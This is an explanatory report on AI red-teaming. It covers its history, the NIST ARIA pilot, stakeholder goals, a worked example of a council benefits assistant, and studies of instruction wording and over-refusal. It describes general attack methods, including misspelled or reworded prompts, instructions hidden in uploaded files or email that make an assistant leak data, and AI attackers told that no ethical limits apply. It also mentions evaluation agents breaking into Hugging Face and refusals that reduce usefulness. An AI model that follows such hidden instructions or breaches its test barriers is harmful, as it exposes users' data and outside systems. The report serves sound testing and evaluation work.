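# Ethical Limits and Stakeholder Goals in AI Red-Teaming

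## What AI red-teaming is and whom it can affect

AI red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that people can find and fix its faults. The attackers, known as the red team, may be employees of the company that built the system, outside specialists, members of the public or other AI systems. They usually attack a chatbot through a prompt, the text that a user types in. They reword the prompt, put it in a story or misspell it until the chatbot produces something it should have refused, such as instructions for making a weapon. If the system is an AI agent, which carries out tasks on a computer by itself, the red team may instead try to make it delete files or leak a password.

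The term "red-teaming" comes from Cold War military exercises in which American officers played the red, or Soviet, side and tried to defeat their own side's plans. Computer security took up the practice in the 1970s, when the US armed forces sent "tiger teams" to break into their own computers, and companies later hired similar teams to attack their networks. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes AI red-teaming as drawing on these security techniques. AI red-teaming differs from the earlier work because anyone who can write can attack a system that answers in ordinary language. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reports that the AI developer Anthropic spent eight months collecting nearly 40,000 attack prompts from 324 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online.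 Much of the work is now automated. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated.

People still use the term "red-teaming" for rather different activities. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as structured testing with adversarial methods, often in a controlled environment, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) recounts. Ofcom uses the term to mean entering prompts into a model to see whether it produces harmful content. Microsoft's red team takes a broader view in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025), which calls for testers to imitate real attacks on the whole product, including the software around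 the model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) found no agreement on what to attack, which attacker to imagine or what should happen afterwards, and warned that red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries "verges on security theater". Outsiders therefore learn very little when a company says only that it has red-teamed a product.

### Benchmarks, attacks and ordinary use

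Red-teamers try to make an AI system fail, and they can change their approach after every answer. A benchmark test instead gives every model the same fixed list of prompts and scores the answers. In a field test, researchers observe ordinary people using a system for ordinary purposes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used all three approaches in a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). According to NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*, testing with fixed prompts, which NIST calls model testing, confirms what an application can do; red-teaming stresses the application and tries to induce risks; and field testing examines good and bad effects in regular use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications and that the pilot had three scenarios: a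 television guide that must not reveal spoilers, a meal planner that must respect dietary needs, and a travel planner that must stick to facts.

One application tested in the pilot report, NIST (2025), was a television guide that was supposed to avoid spoilers. One of the fixed prompts was a plain question about a character's love interests in *Friends*. Red-teamers were instructed to "break" the guardrails, the rules on what the application may and may not tell a user, while field testers tried to learn about a series without having it spoiled. NIST counted a violation when the application released forbidden content or withheld permitted content. Without the second criterion, an application that refused every question would have passed. The spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information, so testers could practise the attack without handling such information.

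The three approaches produced different results. NIST published example scores for how far an application fell short of being valid and reliable, with 10 as the worst possible score. One meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts, 3.39 under attack and 2.80 in field testing. One television guide scored 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29, in the same order. Its poor field score came largely from users, whose questionnaires produced a score of 5.00, compared with 3.58 from NIST's annotators. These are single examples from a pilot, the scores are based on somewhat different questions for each kind of test, and NIST warns against comparing one application with another. Still, anyone who had seen only the fixed-prompt results would have thought better of that television guide than its users did.

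The pilot also opened red-teaming to the public. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI evaluations, ran an online round with ARIA in September and October 2024 that any adult living in the United States could join, and Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled. (NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* lists pilot phases in October and December 2024.) Participants attacked three language models in the same three scenarios. One reason for recruiting so widely was the criticism that in-house teams favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users would name.

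A large red team does not replace field testing, however. Red-teamers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, so their success rate does not show how often customers will meet the same failure. According to NIST, field testing can reveal what content people actually saw, and how often and for whom the effect was good or bad. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends pairing red-teaming with other tests and considering slower effects, such as changes in users' behaviour, as well as the immediate answer.

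### What a successful or failed attack shows

A successful attack shows that a particular method can make a particular version of a system fail, but not that the failure is common or would harm anyone. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to fix a weakness that appears only after a long exchange, say more than 20 turns, because typical users do not behave like that. This argument is reasonable for accidental harm but weak for determined criminals, who have the patience for long exchanges.

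Even a successful attack can be hard to recognise. Across all three kinds of test, NIST asked trained annotators whether applications had violated a guardrail. In 741 initial judgements, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times, or about one time in seven. They were judging material about recipes and television plots. Subtler harms may be harder to judge, so when a report gives a percentage of "successful attacks" involving them, it is reasonable to ask who did the judging.

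A failed attack shows less than a successful one, because the attacker may have been unskilled or the model may not have understood the request. Ofcom reports that ActiveFence, a company that tests models for safety, scores misunderstood requests separately from proper refusals, because a more capable successor might understand the same prompt and comply.

The wording of the red team's instructions also affects the results. Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote them to name different harms, broadly or narrowly, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version against five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, and another AI system judged the responses. Against the largest model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only "physical harm", but 5.3% of the time when they asked specifically how to make the poison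 ricin. Feffer and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrow request triggering the model's refusals while the broad one avoided them. A team that tested only for ricin would have reported that the model was much safer.

Across the whole experiment, changing the area of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack, which shifted them by about 1.31. The experiment relied mainly on one attacker and one automated judge and used no human red-teamers, so the exact figures may not apply to exercises run by people. Whatever the figures, a red-teaming exercise cannot rule out harms that nobody looked for.

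### The four steps of an exercise

Ofcom interviewed experts, spoke to firms and joined real exercises before it described a typical one in four steps:

1. Assemble the red team and set its objectives.
2. Write attack prompts and enter them into the model.
3. Analyse the outputs to see which attacks produced harmful results.
4. Act on the findings, and perhaps publish them.

Ofcom gives the example of a social media platform that wants to add a chatbot that can produce images and sound and that children are likely to use. To test for pornographic content, the platform studies past incidents, asks civil society groups how children usually come across such material, and bases its prompts on the answers. Instructions to human testers often also contain rules of engagement, the written limits on what they may do. The team finds that deliberate misspellings get past the filter. It calculates the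 attack success rate (the share of prompts that produced the harm) and breaks it down by technique. The platform then updates its list of prohibited prompts.

Exercises tend to go wrong at the fourth step. Red-teaming doesn't fix anything by itself, and experts told Ofcom that firms find it difficult to add safeguards afterwards and that some skip the step because they are eager to launch. A firm can retrain the model, add filters or widen the next round of tests. It can also hold back the product. OpenAI limited the release of Voice Engine, a system that imitates voices, after small tests showed a high risk of misuse.

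### Who has a stake in the test

| Party | Its part | What it usually wants |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the AI model | To find serious faults early, and to convince customers that the model is safe |
| Deployer | Puts the model into a product or service | A product that suits its own users and keeps it out of trouble |
| End user | Uses that product or service | Useful answers, without harm or needless refusals |
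| Red team | Attacks the system | Enough access and time to find real faults, fair pay, and protection from legal trouble and distress |
| Evaluation contractor | Designs or runs tests for a paying client | A clear task, credible results and further work |
| Regulator | Writes or enforces the rules | Evidence that it can check and compare |
| Third party | Stands outside the exercise, though the system or the test may affect it | To stay unharmed, and to hear quickly if something goes wrong |

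One organisation can fill two of these roles, as Meta does when it develops models and deploys them in its own services. Where the roles are separate, the deployer may assume that the developer has already done the testing. Kennedy and colleagues see a "responsibility gap" here, since most people who can run expert tests at scale work for the AI laboratories. The developer's tests are a poor substitute for the deployer's own, because a general-purpose model has no particular users until someone puts it into a product. The deployer may also never see the developer's full results.

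Red teams vary widely in expertise and pay. OpenAI invited 50 specialists to test GPT-4 before its release. Each worked 10 to 40 hours, apparently for about $100 an hour, while Anthropic's crowdworkers earned $15 to $20, by Ofcom's account. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid hackers for each weakness they found in its image tools. A member of its safety team was surprised at how many of them knew little about AI and got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

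The law requires only some of these parties to test. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. These are roughly the most capable models, whose failures could do large-scale damage. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can designate others. Article 55 does not require this testing of developers of smaller models outside the group, or of companies that merely build someone else's model into their products.

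### Five ways a test can do harm

A red team sets out to produce failures, and some of those failures have consequences outside the test report.

1. The test reaches outside systems. A hacking exercise gives an AI agent tools and a target, and a gap in the barriers around it can turn practice into a real intrusion, as in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

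2. The test produces dangerous or illegal material. The simulations by Feffer and colleagues yielded a text with usable technical detail on making ricin. With child sexual abuse material, the output itself can be a crime: Ofcom noted in 2024 that UK firms could not test for it directly without exposing themselves to prosecution.

3. The test injures the testers. Automation does not remove this risk, because somebody has to check the output. Machines wrote the attacks in the ricin experiment, and its authors still found themselves reading accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

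4. The test uses people who did not agree to it. If a red team attacks a live service in a way that changes what other customers see, those customers become subjects of the experiment. So does a real woman whose name a tester types into an image generator to see whether it will undress her.

5. The team releases its findings badly. A published attack that still works is a set of instructions for the next attacker. Feffer and colleagues kept their raw attacks and responses from the public and offered them on request to researchers and to the safety teams of the affected developers. But secrecy has a cost too, since by their own argument nobody can interpret an attack success rate without knowing what the attackers were told to do. Where the exact wording is too risky to print, they suggest describing the instructions instead: how long they were, which harms they named, whether they gave examples.

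## Setting objectives that cover developers, deployers and users

Red teams mostly find the harms that somebody asked them to look for, so whoever sets the objectives settles a good part of the result before the attacks begin. Ofcom's outline of an exercise puts this work into its opening step. It really consists of six jobs, and the order matters because each job narrows the next:

1. Name the decision that the test will inform, and the person who owns it.
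2. Fix the exact system that the team will test.
3. List the people whom the system could harm.
4. Build the threat model, a statement of who might cause which harm, to whom and by what route.
5. Choose testers who can recognise those harms.
6. Write the instructions.

A hypothetical British council wants to put an assistant on its website to help people claim housing benefit. As the deployer, the council licenses a language model from a developer and connects it to the council's guidance pages and case records, so that claimants can log in, ask about their claims and upload payslips for the assistant to read. The council has 200 hours of testers' time. Its staff worry about five harms: wrong advice, leaks of personal data, uploaded documents with hidden instructions that the assistant might obey, abusive replies, and help with making weapons.

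### The decision and the exact system

The council could open the assistant to everyone, open it with uploads switched off, or wait. The head of the benefits service makes that choice, so the test plan should name her. Otherwise, the findings may go to a project team that has no power to delay the launch. She should also write down beforehand which results would change her mind. If a single leak of another person's record would make her postpone the launch, the testers know to look hard for one, and nobody can decide afterwards that one leak is tolerable. The test isn't worth paying for if no result would change her mind.

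The testers then need to know exactly which system they are attacking. The council's system consists of a particular version of the model, the council's standing instructions, the guidance pages the model draws on, the records it can open, and any filters on its inputs and outputs. Testing the developer's bare model would not show whether the council's system leaks case records, because the bare model has none to leak. If the council later switches to a newer model, or lets the assistant change records as well as read them, it has a different system and needs to test again.

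### Who could be harmed, and who decides what counts

Claimants are the obvious people to list, but they are a varied group that includes people who read little English, people who use a screen reader, and carers who claim for somebody else. Other people may never use the assistant but still appear in its records, such as a former partner whose new address is in the file.

Testers often leave the question of "risk for whom" unaddressed. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. They tended to judge risk for a generic population, without separately considering groups such as teenagers or older people. Those who reused an existing collection usually adopted its definition of harm too. One interviewee chose mostly prompts about illegal acts because they seemed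 to him the most important and the most straightforward. Another, whose team was building a collection about stigmas, kept only those that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study is a better guide to habits in universities than in companies. But people who reuse the data can inherit those habits. A contractor who downloaded a popular collection for the council would probably get many prompts about crime and none about the deadline for challenging a benefits decision.

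*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, asks whose interests red-teaming protects and who gets to define a failure. The researchers conducted 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events. Their main criticism of such events is that people may attack a system a company has already built but have no direct say in systems still under development. They ask, "Is the public an object being secured, or a resource being used?" They credit the events with teaching people how these systems fail, but they also want a wider debate about what safety people can reasonably expect. That debate would start from everyday experiences of harm and happen early enough to affect the design.

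This is a reason for the council to talk to claimants' groups before it writes the threat model, while they can still add a harm to the list. It also matters for marking the answers. Council staff might pass any answer that agrees with the guidance page, while a claimant might fail the same answer because it left out the deadline or she couldn't follow it.

Singh and colleagues also argue that red-teamers rely too heavily on typing prompts. Military and security red teams also examine the organisation around a system, because accidents often grow out of ordinary routines. Singh and colleagues cite research on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Challenger space shuttle. Suppose benefit rates change every April and nobody at the council is responsible for updating the guidance pages. The assistant will then give everybody wrong advice, with no attacker involved. A tester typing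 prompts in February would miss this problem, but might find it in five minutes by asking who updates the pages.

Interviews and observation are good evidence of how practitioners think, but they can't show that a test planned with the public finds more faults than one planned without it. The case for consulting claimants early rests more on fairness and common sense than on measured results.

### Building the threat model

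Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls the threat model the core design feature of a red-teaming exercise. The threat model determines which tests are allowed and what counts as a harmful answer. CSET's worked examples each have six parts: the system, its permissions, the people involved, the weakness, the consequences and a possible defence.

One example is a company assistant that can read and send email. An attacker hides instructions in a message, and the assistant follows them and sends out private company data. The other is a general chatbot that gives false legal advice to a user with no legal training, who relies on it in court and could be fined. A team that considered only malicious users would miss the chatbot example, because it involves no attack.

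The council's threat model, in shortened form, might look like this:

| Harm | Who sets it off | Route | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | A claimant with an honest question | The assistant misstates a rule or leaves out a deadline | The claimant, who loses money or has to repay it |
| Data leak | A nosy or malicious user | The assistant shows somebody else's record | The person in the record, and anyone else it names |
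| Malicious document | A fraudster | The assistant obeys instructions hidden in an uploaded file | Other claimants and the council |
| Abusive reply | An upset user, or nobody in particular | The assistant answers rudeness with rudeness, or insults a user unprompted | The claimant |
| Help with weapons | A malicious user | The user talks the assistant out of a refusal | People who may live nowhere near the council |

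Each party would write a different table on its own. The developer sells one model to many customers and worries about the rare user who would use any of their products to do serious harm, so the person in its second column is an attacker. The council has legal duties over personal data and worries about a screenshot of its assistant swearing at a pensioner, so it adds fraudsters and people trying to embarrass it. Claimants would put themselves in that column, as users who are typically honest, worried about the rent and likely to believe what the assistant tells them.

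In a review of earlier research, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues similarly report that developers often prioritise technical reproducibility and whether a model behaves as its makers intend, while policy teams focus on regulation and reputation. Users, especially those from marginalised groups, may care more about harms they have experienced, such as being misgendered, but formal tests seldom cover these harms.

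Which tools are useful also depends on the threat model. CSET compares this to testing a bank's security. A bank worried about burglars would give its red team lockpicks, while one worried about someone persuading an employee to open the vault would give them personnel files. A team with the wrong tools may find nothing and lead the bank to believe it is safe.

Red-teaming software has the same limitation, since its makers built it with certain attacks in mind. CSET examined 23 tools, 18 of which could run tests directly. More than half of those used an AI system to score the answers, and none explicitly provided for human scoring. A ready-made tool that hides instructions in files could save the council time when testing how its system handles malicious documents. It would be little help in testing for wrong advice, because somebody who knows the benefit rules has to read the answers.

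### Dividing 200 hours between five harms

The council now has five harms to test and too little time to test them all thoroughly. It asks the developer, its own staff and a group of claimants to score each harm from 1 (a minor concern) to 5 (a grave one). It then adds up the scores and divides the 200 hours of testing in proportion to each harm's total. Wrong advice gets 10 of the 48 points, so it gets about 42 hours.

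| Harm | Developer | Council | Claimants | Total | Hours | Hours without claimants' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 42 | 29 |
| Data leaks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 50 | 46 |
| Malicious documents | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 38 | 46 |
| Abusive replies | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 42 | 46 |
| Help with weapons | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 29 | 34 |

(Rounding makes each column of hours come to 201.)

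If the claimants are left out, wrong advice drops from joint second place to last. The council would then spend more time checking whether a benefits assistant can help build a weapon than whether it gives correct benefits advice, even though council staff scored the weapons risk at 1. The developer and the council both described their concerns sensibly and in good faith, but neither ranked wrong advice first.

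The table is useful because it records the disagreement, but it doesn't prove that the division is fair. Adding the scores assumes that a 5 from the developer, who is thinking of mass casualties, measures the same thing as a 5 from a claimant who is thinking of eviction. It also gives more influence to people who score generously. The council gave 18 points and the claimants only 13. If the council scaled the scores so that each party had equal weight, wrong advice would get about 45 hours.

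Whoever writes the list of harms has even more power. If they split "wrong advice" into wrong advice about eligibility and wrong advice about deadlines, and give each part the original scores, the two together receive 69 hours instead of 42, even though nobody's concerns have changed. A claimants' group might also have added a sixth harm that nobody else thought of, such as an assistant that refuses to discuss a claim because the claimant mentions domestic violence.

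The table also has only one column for all claimants, from a student to a widower of 80, and none for the former partner in the case file. The hours a harm needs don't closely match its importance either. If the developer has already tested thoroughly for weapons, a short check that the council's version still refuses could be enough. A grave harm may also deserve a minimum number of hours, whatever its score. It makes sense to try several sets of scores in the table and see which harms' results change a lot. The result for wrong advice does, so the parties should discuss it before anyone books a tester.

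### Choosing testers who can recognise the harm

A skilled hacker could get the assistant to misstate the rules on savings without noticing the error. The council needs welfare advisers and people who have claimed benefits to test for wrong advice, and security testers to test how the assistant handles malicious documents. Claimants who do this work need pay and support, as other testers do.

A model's faults can also differ between languages. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who had asked a model whether long use of a mobile phone would affect his eyesight. In English the model warned him, harshly and sarcastically, that he would ruin his vision, while in Chinese it told him not to worry and to carry on. A tester who worked in only one language would have found only one of these faults. Several interviewees said they could use help from other fields, but none had worked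 with anyone outside computer science specifically on red-teaming.

Kennedy and colleagues propose recruiting from the whole population. In their public red-teaming model, a public body helps to organise the exercise, members of the public attack the systems, and companies that build products on other firms' models submit them for testing. They argue that this would help small companies that can't afford a red team, and would bring in people who know the norms and language of the place where a product will run. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran three such exercises in 2024:

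- The online round of NIST's ARIA pilot was a contest to produce as many violations as possible.
- An event in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security, used red-teamers chosen from among the 30 highest scorers in that round. They worked in two teams on office software from four owners. They had to produce failures in six categories of risk, and also to judge whether the official list behind those categories was any use to a red team.
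- In the last months of 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority joined Humane Intelligence in an exercise on bias across nine countries and languages, partly in person and partly online.

The published results are limited. Kennedy and colleagues call the CAMLIS results "scientifically significant" and say that the Singapore exercise produced data for building new benchmarks. They do not report how many failures were found in any of the three exercises, or compare the findings with what an in-house team would have found on the same systems. Several of them also work for Humane Intelligence. Their paper is therefore decent evidence that a public body can organise such an event, even across borders, but weak evidence that the public finds harms that professionals miss.

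The design also only partly answers the criticism from Singh and colleagues, because participants still attacked finished systems, in scenarios or categories that the organisers had chosen. CAMLIS at least asked its testers what they thought of the categories. But it picked its red team by score, and people who are good at breaking a chatbot aren't necessarily good at noticing when its advice would hurt someone. The council could use an open contest to look for data leaks and abusive replies, but it would do better to recruit testers through welfare charities to look for wrong advice.

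### Writing the instructions

Even with the right testers, the wording of their instructions can change what they find. The study of instructions by Feffer and colleagues is the most detailed evidence on this so far. Across the 228 past exercises and methods that they reviewed, the instructions differed along 13 dimensions. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names the area of harm, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine concern the set-up:

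- the expertise that testers need
- the target, and how testers reach it
- what testers may and may not do
- whether they attack, judge the answers, or both
- how someone decides that an attack has worked
- the format for reporting it
- limits on time or on the number of attempts
- whether testers work at the same time or separately
- what reward they get

Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and testers had between half an hour and two weeks, depending on the exercise. Some instructions did not explain what would count as a harmful answer. Organisers often told human testers what they must not do, whereas AI attackers were commonly told that no legal or ethical limits applied, probably because they would otherwise have refused the work.

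The experiment was based on five real documents from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each one to name one of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at one of three levels of detail. The broadest instructions, for example, named "autonomy harm", the middle level named loss of copyright, and the narrowest added the example of reproducing a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*.

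The AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each of the 45 versions and tried them on all five target models. Its first attempts failed, so the researchers used a method that repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's reply. The AI judge scored each final reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack. After technical failures, 20,812 of the 22,500 results remained.

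| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Specificity | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The figures for specificity average quite different patterns. As the instructions became narrower, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. So broad instructions do not always beat narrow ones. Narrow instructions concentrate the attack, and Feffer and colleagues suggest that this backfires both on closely guarded topics such as ricin and on topics that leave few ideas to try.

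They suggest that length matters because short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows, long ones supply material for a convincing cover story, and medium ones restrict the attacker without giving it much useful material. That is a guess, though a reasonable one. Once their statistical model accounted for the other differences, short instructions did better than long ones.

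The results for examples and definitions need more caution. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, as in an experiment, but the examples and definitions came with the original documents. Only the instructions from Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had examples, so the gap between 21.7% and 14.4% reflects a difference between two documents and three others that differ from them in many ways. The results for definitions have the same problem because only Meta and the AI Security Institute supplied them. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that something else about those documents could explain the differences.

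They also repeated the work with an unnamed leading commercial model. When it was the target, fewer attacks succeeded, and instruction length made no significant difference when its results were analyzed alone. When it was the attacker, more attacks succeeded, and the effects were in the same directions as before. But in the main statistical test, the effects of examples and definitions became significant only after the researchers stopped adjusting separately for differences between the five source documents.

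Specificity, length, examples and definitions together explained only about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. Adding the target model, the kind of harm and the source document raised this to about 10%.

The biggest doubt for the council is whether the findings apply to people. All five documents were written for human testers, but the experiment gave them to an AI. Feffer and colleagues suspect that definitions of harm lowered the success rate partly by making the AI refuse. A welfare adviser won't refuse to continue after reading a definition of bad advice. The researchers also say that simulations can't replace studies with human participants. The largest model they targeted was compressed, which may have weakened its protections.

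A success rate also counts trivial and grave failures equally. Some attacks barely targeted the intended harm. For example, one that was developed from a short instruction about copyright asked for an original game concept in the style of *Cyberpunk 2077*, "without being a direct copy".

So the council shouldn't choose its wording to get the highest success rate. A definition of wrong advice that claimants have agreed is worth including even if it lowers the count, because it keeps testers on the failures that matter and helps them judge answers consistently. Examples are probably worth including too, in some variety, so that testers don't all copy the same one. As for specificity, the council can split the 42 hours on wrong advice. Half of the testers could receive a broad instruction:

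> Get the assistant to give advice that would cost a claimant money. Ask as a real claimant would. An answer fails if it is wrong, if it leaves out something the claimant needed to know, or if the claimant could not act on it.

The other half of the testers could receive the same text with a narrower opening, such as "Get the assistant to misstate the deadline for challenging a decision". The council should keep both versions with the results so the head of the benefits service can see what each group was trying to do.

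## Settling conflicts between developers, deployers and users

The developer, the council and the claimants could agree on the objectives and still disagree about what to do with the results. They could all accept the same list of wrong answers but dispute whether to make the assistant more cautious, delay the launch, look beyond the official checklist, or act on a fault that harms people outside the contract. Both sides of each dispute have a reasonable case.

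### Safety against usefulness

The easiest way to stop an assistant from giving bad answers is to make it refuse more often. Taken too far, this causes over-refusal, in which the assistant rejects legitimate requests.

Suppose the council's benefits assistant gets 10,000 questions a month, all of them legitimate, and the testers try it on two settings.

| | Normal setting | Stricter setting | Change |
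|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 9,400 | 8,700 | −700 |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 100 | −300 |
| Refusals | 200 | 1,200 | +1,000 |

The stricter setting prevents 300 wrong answers but causes 1,000 extra refusals. It is therefore worthwhile only if an average wrong answer does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as an average refusal.

The parties can agree on that arithmetic and still want different settings, because they bear different costs. Here are some invented figures:

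| Who bears the cost | Wrong answer | Refusal | Ratio | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | £4 | £2 | 2.0 | Normal |
| Council | £15 | £6 | 2.5 | Normal |
| Claimant who can easily phone instead | £90 | £10 | 9.0 | Stricter |
| Claimant who can't | £90 | £40 | 2.3 | Normal |

The council pays for a phone call after most refusals, but it never hears about many wrong answers because the claimant loses the money without reporting it. The developer worries that a product that refuses too often will lose customers. For claimants who can't easily phone because they are deaf or work during office hours, a refusal may be nearly as bad as a mistake.

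Three of the four rows favour the normal setting, so a vote would choose it, but adding up the costs favours the stricter one. If one claimant in five can't easily phone, a wrong answer costs everyone together £109 and an average refusal costs £24, a ratio of about 4.5. The stricter setting would still leave that fifth of claimants worse off. If the council offered to call them back, and this cut their cost of a refusal to £15, their own ratio would rise to 6 and they would be better off with the stricter setting too. It is therefore worth looking for ways to lower the cost of a refusal before arguing about the setting.

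The ratio also counts all wrong answers equally, though some do more harm than others. The council may want the stricter setting for questions about eviction and the normal one for questions about office hours. Requests for help with weapons need their own setting, because one bad answer could do more harm than any number of refusals.

Cybersecurity has a harder version of the same conflict, because defenders and attackers need the same tools. A port scanner, for example, finds open ports on a network, which a security team may want to close and a criminal may want to exploit. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI tests models for such misuse. Scale sells this testing to leading AI laboratories, businesses and public bodies.

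Scale's graders score what the user asked for before they read the model's answer, so that a harmless answer can't make a malicious request look innocent. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. A working scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Scale also writes four versions of a topic to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, and it counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

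In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written misuse prompts. An AI judge counted a violation when an answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, did worst, with violations on 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

Those percentages measure only half of Scale's own standard, because a model could score under 1% by using good judgement or by refusing nearly everything. The prompts were also single messages, although Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring whole conversations and testing models as coding agents. They argue that refusing to explain a port scanner protects no one, since attackers can turn to a more permissive model. This argument is persuasive for basic explanations but weaker for help that no freely available model can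 give.

Other tests score both kinds of failure. Scale Labs, part of the same company, publishes the FORTRESS leaderboard, which gives each model one score for harmful content and another for refusing harmless requests. It ranks the models by the harm score and puts the refusal score in brackets, so a buyer who looks only at the ranking will miss how often a model refuses harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models balance the two. Any single score of this kind depends on a rate for trading one kind of failure against the other, like the council's 3.3, and a buyer should find out what that rate is.

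The choice of what to refuse also needs a reason that the parties can debate. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by five properties: how much it would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack would be, how much it would help defenders, how often legitimate users ask for it, and how technically complex it is. In one example, three leading models refused a request, then carried out the same actions when the request had a different introduction. Such a refusal wastes honest users' time and barely slows an attacker who can reword the request.

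### Launch date against repair

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is the best account of what happens when a finding threatens a launch. It comes from China and draws on interviews with 17 people who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including technology company employees, outside contractors, university researchers and people on government projects. The researchers recruited them through professional and social networks and through recommendations from other participants. Two of the interviews were trials, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. The researchers labelled the themes in the transcripts and grouped the 266 labels into 31 categories.

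Interviews like these can show how pressure works, but not how common it is. More than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and people who recommend each other may have similar complaints. Chinese regulation also shaped some of their work.

Eleven participants described red-teaming that began after the software had been built, and four described testing just before public release. Ren and colleagues describe this as treating red-teaming as "the last pass". By then, a serious finding means reworking a finished product, and the person who reports it becomes a nuisance. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid trouble later. A woman who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up said that early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements. Her colleagues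 joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

The sides were also not always evenly matched. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Few junior testers will insist on a delay when senior engineers outnumber them.

There is still a decent case for launching on time, because a delay keeps claimants waiting on the phone. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also accepts that organisations need not address every risk that a red team identifies. The council can launch with some clumsily worded answers, for example, and improve them later.

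But this argument can be made about every fault, including grave ones. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six well-known exercises, including those on GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. All six found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. The repairs may have been good enough, but the public accounts often left out the details outsiders needed to judge them. The paper also suggests why a test may never stop a launch. Conflicting interests may discourage internal teams from recommending that a model be withheld, while outside teams are freer to recommend it but often have no power to enforce it.

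Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, when changes are cheaper and less likely to disrupt anyone's schedule. In the Data & Society policy brief *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues say organisations should have the staff and money for repairs in place before the exercise starts. For the council, that means booking the developer's engineers for the weeks after the test. If it announces a launch for the morning after testing ends, it leaves no time for difficult repairs.

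### Compliance against discovery

A company that must satisfy a regulator wants a test with a clear pass mark, while a red team wants freedom to look for faults that nobody has listed. In Ren and colleagues' interviews, this conflict was often settled in favor of the test with a clear pass mark.

One outside expert tested a chatbot that a government body had developed. He received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce any of them. Another man worked on a four-person team at a social media platform whose AI system commented on users' posts. The team divided up a keyword list and discussed only the words assigned to them. An engineer at an online shop said her employer wouldn't be the least compliant company on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least".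 She thought that being the safest would spoil the customer's experience, and that regulators were unlikely to single out a company that was bad but not the worst.

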